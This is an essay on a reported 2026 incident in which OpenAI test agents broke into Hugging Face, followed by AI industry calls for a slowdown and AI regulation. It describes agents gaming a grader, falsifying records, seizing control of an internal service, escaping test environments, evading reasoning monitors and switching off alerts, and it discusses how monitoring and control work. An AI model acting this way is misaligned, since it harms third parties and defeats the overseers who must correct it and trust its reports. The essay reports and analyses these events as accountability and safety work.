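OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject flags obtained that way, so they attacked another company to fool the grader. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

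If the agents were only seeking answers, OpenAI could largely solve the problem by keeping answers out of reach. An agent that tries to deceive whoever is assessing it is harder to deal with, because developers rely on assessments to decide whether a model is safe. METR found entries that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the falsifications it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to trick software rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

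### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had warnings well before July. Agents were leaving each other messages during training in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand what the messages meant.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service during ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
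| 4–5 July | The service crashes, and staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service, fixes the known flaw and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | None; Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
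| 19 July | An alert reveals agents inside OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigates, links the two incidents on 20 July and tells the public on 21 July |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and four days from Hugging Face's announcement, to connect the intrusion to its own test. It acted quickly after the alert on 19 July, but nobody at OpenAI had stopped the attack on purpose. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

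OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Agents had just seized control of part of its research infrastructure, and the company treated this as a software fault to patch, without asking why its models were doing such things. Within about a day, the models had found another way out.

OpenAI's response after 20 July was much more thorough. It stopped ExploitGym, locked away the research model and halted further training of it and of models derived from it. It is rebuilding its test environments with several independent barriers. It has also expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning (chain of thought). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is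 encouraging, though it is easier to design a monitor to catch an attack when the company already knows what the attack looked like.

OpenAI also deserves credit for letting outsiders in while it was still investigating. It first planned a two-day visit for METR's team, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. But it chose the period they could study, limited them to seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. It did not let them judge its safeguards or its own investigation. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. METR stands by its findings and says that its report notes any important removals by OpenAI.

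There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They did not catch the model lying, but they admit that they might not have noticed if it had.

### Did the models reach OpenAI's "critical" level?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development if a model can, on its own, break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's description of what happened in July comes close to this, saying that the agents discovered new vulnerabilities and showed they could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

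There are three reasons to place the models below the threshold: they broke into few organisations, they relied partly on credentials that people had left in public, and they had hundreds of agents working together. The last reason is weak, since anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run hundreds.

METR's team did not rule on the question, which was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. That makes the models' ability unsurprising but does not settle whether it was critical. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, had come near a critical threshold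 in cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so OpenAI is paying something for caution. Still, Anthropic also rewrote its policy as its models approached a threshold, and outsiders have reason to compare the old and new wording closely.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, and doing so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation.

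OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell because, according to Bonta, OpenAI has refused to give details of them all.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a $2,500 fine for each violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the changes would probably matter more than the fines.

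In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that California seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the major AI companies have found. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and notices to the organisations affected. No court has ruled on the allegations. In both sides' accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, but they disagree about how it found out. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July in its technical report.

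OpenAI says every major developer has this problem. If that is true, it may help OpenAI in court, but it also means that people can't avoid the problem by trusting a different major developer.

### Anthropic's incidents and the newest test results

Anthropic has disclosed less serious lapses of its own. In April 2026 it published a system card describing its safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and reported there that an early version of the model had escaped from a closed test environment and emailed a researcher. A tester had told it to try, but the model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

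Anthropic's later tests show a large improvement. In November, Help Net Security reported on trials in which Anthropic weakened the test environment to see whether its models would exploit the weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and the new Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Anthropic rates the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. A 3% rate is still uncomfortable for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, although these scenarios were designed to elicit this behaviour and ordinary work offers fewer opportunities for it.

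OpenAI's results from the same month are more mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to passages of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's new safeguards depend partly on such monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

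Good results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not, and the test cannot reveal the difference. Anthropic itself says this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

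A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that its good behaviour is fake, and can also make it behave worse. The agents in July knew they were taking a test, and broke into a real company to pass it. A model might also do something in a simulation that it would refuse to do if it thought the victims were real. Because suspicion can change behaviour in either direction, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks, and developers need to check it against records of what their models do in ordinary use.

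### Loss of control, or an accident to learn from?

One of METR's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. On this view, developers are building systems faster than they are learning to contain them. OpenAI had weeks of warnings, an expert security team and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, but its agents still escaped twice. Future models will be better at finding gaps and perhaps at hiding what they do, so the next failure may be harder to see.

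Others can reasonably compare the July incident to an early industrial accident. It did limited damage, and OpenAI announced it within a day of making the connection, then published a long account that its competitors can use. The causes also look fixable. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded cheating during training, and that its research models lacked safeguards it already used in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%.

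OpenAI clearly failed the test of competence in July. Whether it can pass in future depends on how deep-rooted the causes are. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that investigators should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the root causes. METR's own investigation of the attack did not cover those questions. If OpenAI removed the faulty rewards and outsiders then found that new models did not tamper with their surroundings, even when given impossible tasks and no extra safeguards, the comparison with an industrial accident would look much stronger. It would also help if developers began to catch incidents before the victims did, and if serious incidents became rarer relative to the number of agents in use.

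Another escape from the rebuilt environments would suggest that developers cannot reliably control their systems, especially if the monitors missed it. Evidence that retrained models had stopped cheating only where they expected someone to look would suggest the same. The details of OpenAI's 80-odd incidents would already help show whether control is improving, but the company has not released them all.

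## Should companies be believed when they ask to be slowed down?

During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for the industry to slow down, while their own companies kept training and releasing stronger models. They could do both without hypocrisy, because a company can fear what it is building and still expect to lose if it stops alone. But a company with no such fear could make the same request to impress investors or hold back smaller rivals. What a company gives up to slow down is better evidence of its beliefs than the request itself.

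### Why a frightened company may still race

In a simple model, two identical companies each choose whether to race or pause. Points stand for profit, influence and whatever else a company wants. If both race or both pause, each gets 5 points. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. The probability of a catastrophe is 30% if both race, 20% if only one does and 5% if neither does. If a catastrophe happens, each company loses C points, whoever caused it.

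A company's expected result is its points minus the probability of catastrophe times C. For example, if both companies race and C is 10, each expects 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both race | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 25 | −2.5 | 3 | −3 | 3.75 |
| 40 | −7 | 0 | −6 | 3 |

When C is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, and 6 instead of 4.5 if the rival pauses. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4.5 if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 25, a company should still race if its rival races, because racing gives −2.5 and pausing gives −3, but it should pause if its rival pauses. When C is 40, pausing is better in both cases, even though a company that pauses alone does badly.

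Racing brings a company 3 more points than pausing whatever its rival does, but it also raises the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is racing and by 15 if the rival has paused. Racing is therefore the better choice against a racing rival if C is below 30, but against a paused rival only if C is below 20.

If C is between 20 and 30, verification may be enough, because each company wants to pause if the other does and inspectors can check that it has. Their assurance need not be perfect. At C = 25, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so, though at C = 21 it would have to be about 86% sure. Below 20, proof that the rival has paused doesn't help, because a company does best by racing while its rival pauses. An agreement between such companies also needs a penalty for racing. At C = 10, the penalty must exceed 2 points to make pausing the better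 choice whatever the rival does. Above 30, a company would pause without any agreement.

Real companies disagree about the danger. If one company puts C at 10, it will race regardless, and a rival that puts C at 25 will then race too, so the less worried company's estimate leads both to race. C also covers only the company's own loss. The public could lose far more, so a gamble that makes sense for a company may be terrible for everyone else.

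In every row of the table, each company does better if both pause than if both race. Even a company that worries little about catastrophe therefore has a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, and a reason to keep racing until it gets them. A company that asks for a slowdown while racing could have a C of 5 or of 29, so doing both is not proof of deep fear or bad faith.

The example leaves out an important belief at Anthropic, that some companies would build dangerous AI more safely than others. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this with numbers. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it wins the race, and 60% if anyone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but any company can use it.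 If two companies each think they are the more careful one, both will race, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race among teams that each have a certain skill at building AI and choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Disaster becomes more likely when the teams are more hostile to one another, and it can become more likely when more of them compete, especially if haste matters more than skill. It also becomes more likely as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to take less care. Transparency makes restraint easier when inspectors confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit, but it may make restraint harder when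 it shows that the rival has nearly caught up.

### The calls of June, July and September

Anthropic made its first call for a slowdown option on 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*. As Scientific American quoted it, the company argued that humanity should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and society could keep up. In another passage, which appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic promised that the Anthropic Institute would do research and help build the systems that a credible slowdown would require, but it didn't promise to slow down.

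The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

"Employees" is a slightly misleading word for the signatories, who included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer Mark Chen. They have a good deal of say over how fast their companies move, yet the statement contains a request only to the US government and none to the companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

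Altman was also changing his tone. After the July attack, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defenses against new capabilities, according to Axios.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

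His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check its safety practices and any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
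3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The company can take only the first step by itself, and that step makes it possible to check whether development has slowed but does not slow it. The second step would change the pace. The legal difficulty is real, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for good reasons, though it does not stop one company from slowing down alone.

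In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If companies in democratic countries held back, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on. By September he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind about slowing down, but he still rejects stopping. The events of the summer justify some change of mind. He had dismissed coordination between democracies as futile because of their rivals, and those events don't explain why it should work now, except that he considers the danger greater and the American lead large enough to give up some of it.

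Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed slower development on the day Amodei's essay appeared. These endorsements are useful because a company that expects its competitors to slow down has more reason to do so itself. At C = 25 in the example, 40% confidence that the rival will slow down would be enough. But a chief executive gives up almost nothing by expressing support in public, and the others would have been foolish to treat it as a commitment.

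### What the companies then did

The documented slowdowns took place at OpenAI and Anthropic and affected different stages of training. In pretraining, the first large stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
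| July–August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs, then the release of GPT-6 Astra by early September |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | New GPT-6.2 models in November |
| November onwards | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation, by at least six weeks | Work on existing models |

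OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It resumed this work piece by piece as it improved security. When OpenAI published the paper on 18 August, many tasks involving its new Astra model were still paused, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

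OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release on 7 August because of its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. But Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, began reaching users only about four weeks later, in the days before 6 September. OpenAI's framework allows development to continue once the safeguards are adequate, so the release did not by itself break a promise. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer.

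The second interruption came on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. In November, OpenAI said it had paused in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. The company wrote that it had acted "at a real competitive cost", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

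OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that after the Hugging Face attack, a quarter of the engineers on the company's production systems temporarily stopped developing new features to work on safety. The remark appears in InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a conference discussion between Brockman and Altman.

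These were real interruptions, and they probably set OpenAI back somewhat. But they mostly show that OpenAI will stop to repair something that has visibly gone wrong. Any sensible company would do that, even one that gave little thought to catastrophe, because another break-in would bring lawsuits and frighten customers. The interruptions are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that seemed to be working.

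Anthropic did not join OpenAI's summer pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and acknowledged that less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. A company with better safeguards does have less reason to pause, but Anthropic's first public response to a rival's slowdown was to explain why it didn't have to slow down too.

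Anthropic later postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, chiefly to protect the models from theft and to improve their alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei states that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic gave something up before an accident forced it to.

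Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that other measures came with it. Anthropic suspended the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its software for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models. This rule directly addresses recursive self-improvement, and came weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

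Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic risked almost half of it. But he had written in September that an extra year or two was needed to make a great difference to safety, and six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. The delay is long enough to hurt the company but provides little of the extra time he wants. One company could hardly delay that long alone, which is his argument for binding the others.

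Outsiders also can't easily tell what the delay changed. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. That makes an outright lie less likely, but a company can truthfully announce that it postponed a training run without revealing how much the postponement slowed its work.

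Meanwhile, other companies kept advancing. Constantin noted that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, although Hassabis had endorsed slowing down in September. Fortune reported that OpenAI estimated that same month that its agents were already producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. A pause of a few weeks sets a company back less if its work goes faster afterward.

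On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But according to Constantin, the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Without a specified limit or anyone to check compliance, the proposal cannot yet stop a training run.

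OpenAI's chief scientist has already published the company's perplexity scores, which could help to establish a common limit. Until there is one, though, the scores are mainly useful to rivals, who can see how far ahead or behind they are. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that kind of information made the race more dangerous.

### The case for disbelieving them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Expensive rules can protect large companies from competition, because they can afford auditors, lawyers and secure data centres more easily than start-ups can. A slowdown might also keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei comes close to advertising this advantage when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the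 United States' lead in AI".

The design of the rules is a better guide than the motives of the people proposing them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares start-ups. Amodei's outline for a federal law would also leave states free to go further in most areas and would not let companies escape liability merely by complying. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, despite sharply criticizing Anthropic's wider strategy. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single weak national rule that overrode state laws and protected it in court. OpenAI's 2025 request for a shield from state laws fits Sacks's charge better than Amodei's outline does.

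The complaint about freezing the order of the companies is harder to answer. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would keep the leader in front, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability would let trailing developers catch up. Amodei wants speed limits. There may be good safety reasons for that choice, since an abrupt leap is harder to test than steady progress, but it also suits a company near the front. OpenAI's thresholds would disadvantage a leader more, but OpenAI has not said where they should be.

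The timing of share sales is another reason for suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before its June call, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. An article in the Miami Herald said, "The safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar." When a company selling shares warns that AI may soon build itself, it also tells investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful.

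But a request for speed limits is a sign to investors that growth might slow, which ought to reduce what they will pay. Anthropic's delay in November was even worse news for anyone who valued the company on its next model. Timing is also weak evidence of motive when warnings are so frequent. Anthropic had published safety warnings for years before it tried to sell shares, and almost any date in 2026 was close to some release or financing. The coincidence is a reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't enough to establish a motive. Altman's motive for postponing OpenAI's share sale is similarly unclear. He cited safety, but a company facing investigations over escaped agents might have wanted to wait anyway.

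Politics made it less risky for companies to ask to be slowed down. Within two weeks of Amodei's essay, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. A company that expects the government to refuse new rules can safely request them, get credit for responsibility and go on as before. Such requests will become riskier if the Congress that sits from January takes them seriously.

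Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals will change to suit Anthropic's interests, which could happen even if everyone involved is honest. If Karpf is right, who sets the pace matters more than whether they are sincere, because an honest executive who controls the pace can change their mind and speed up. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is a fair precedent for that worry. Amodei's plan partly addresses it by giving governments a large role in the second and third steps, and he agrees that society must have a say in how the technology is used. For now, however, Anthropic decides when its own delay begins and ends.

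Mowshowitz makes a different complaint about Anthropic's effect on other companies. Anthropic pursues what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and so pushes competitors to copy them. Amodei concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the acceleration. The reply is that the other companies would be racing regardless. That argument was strong when Anthropic was small but is weaker now that it is a leading company, with much more influence over how fast its rivals think they must go.

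None of this makes a shared slowdown a bad policy. In the two-company example, an enforceable pause helps both companies whether or not either is sincere. A government should therefore judge the proposal on its merits, without waiting to find out whether Amodei or Altman is sincere. But it has good reason not to let them draft the rules, since a company's motives are most likely to show in the exemptions, the starting date and the exact limit.

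### Actions that would be hard to fake

An action is good evidence of sincerity if it requires a sacrifice that a company that was only pretending wouldn't make. Moving more than 100 people away from building capabilities comes fairly close to meeting that standard. Their old work slows down regardless of what competitors do, and the staff will know if the transfer was only on paper. The move would be stronger evidence if they were still in their new jobs a year later.

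More detail would make the delays more convincing. Anthropic could let its embedded evaluators confirm when it had originally planned to start the postponed run, how much compute the run would have used and what the chips were used for instead. OpenAI could do the same for its two pauses. Evaluators could publish a yes or no without revealing how strong an unreleased model was, which would avoid giving rivals a reason to speed up.

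A developer could also commit in advance to a joint pause by naming the competitors that would have to stop, the proof it would accept and the penalty it would face for cheating. This would show that it wanted a working agreement, because a company that only wanted the reputation for having asked would keep the terms vague. It would not show that the company feared catastrophe, since even a company with C at 10 does better under an enforced joint pause.

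One test of the charge of regulatory capture is whether AI companies support laws that would hurt their own business. The most persuasive example would be a leading developer using its money and political favours to push for a limit on AI development that let its competitors catch up, or for penalties that applied to it first. Anthropic's $20 million donation to supporters of AI safeguards is a start, though it is small compared with the valuation the company was seeking.

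The hardest action to fake is holding back a valuable model while a competitor sells one just as good. In the example, a company that pauses while its rival races must rate the harm from a catastrophe above 30, because at any lower figure it would do better by racing. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Suppose Google or OpenAI releases a much stronger model that month and Anthropic's security work is unfinished. If Anthropic kept waiting and let outsiders confirm that the work was the reason, it would provide far better evidence of its sincerity than either of Amodei's essays. If it instead concluded that the remaining work could safely be done during training, the sceptics would have a strong case.

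## Could national law and outside inspectors replace trust?

Passengers do not need to trust an aircraft maker, because a public agency inspects its planes and can ground them. Regulation could do the same for frontier AI if it let outsiders see what developers were doing and gave someone the power to stop them. The laws passed so far do much more to inform outsiders than to let them intervene.

### What the laws require

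California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

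The duty to follow the framework is useful because it lets a court enforce a promise that would otherwise be voluntary. But a company may change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 53, a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic withdrew in February, would therefore bind a company only until the company rewrote it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on more general laws. The state would need a wider definition to learn about escapes while they are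 still minor.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to oversee developers. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the European market.

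| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
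| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Only the European fine is likely to worry a large developer. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Voluntary rules and a sudden order from Washington

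The United States has no comparable federal law. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that partly restored this oversight. PPC Land (2026) describes its main mechanism as a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days ahead, and the order states that it does not require licensing. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

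Amodei soon asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Licensed outsiders or a government agency would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and to protect companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

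That same week, the government blocked two models without any such system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The episode showed that a government can stop a frontier model quickly. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped the right models, or whether it would have treated a more favoured company the same way.

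The next federal step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was gentler. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an executive order that day, which does bind federal agencies and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

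The Accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

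Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee a good audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is fair, because a company free to choose its own auditor can choose an undemanding one. The White House has been considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Common standards for auditors would be a sensible place to start.

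For now, American developers must comply with state transparency laws and export controls, and with the AI Act if they sell in Europe. The Accord and the reviews before release are voluntary.

### Inspectors inside the company

Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to stay inside the company, unlike ordinary auditors, who visit, ask for documents and leave. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic has set up the most developed arrangement so far, with two main partners on different terms.

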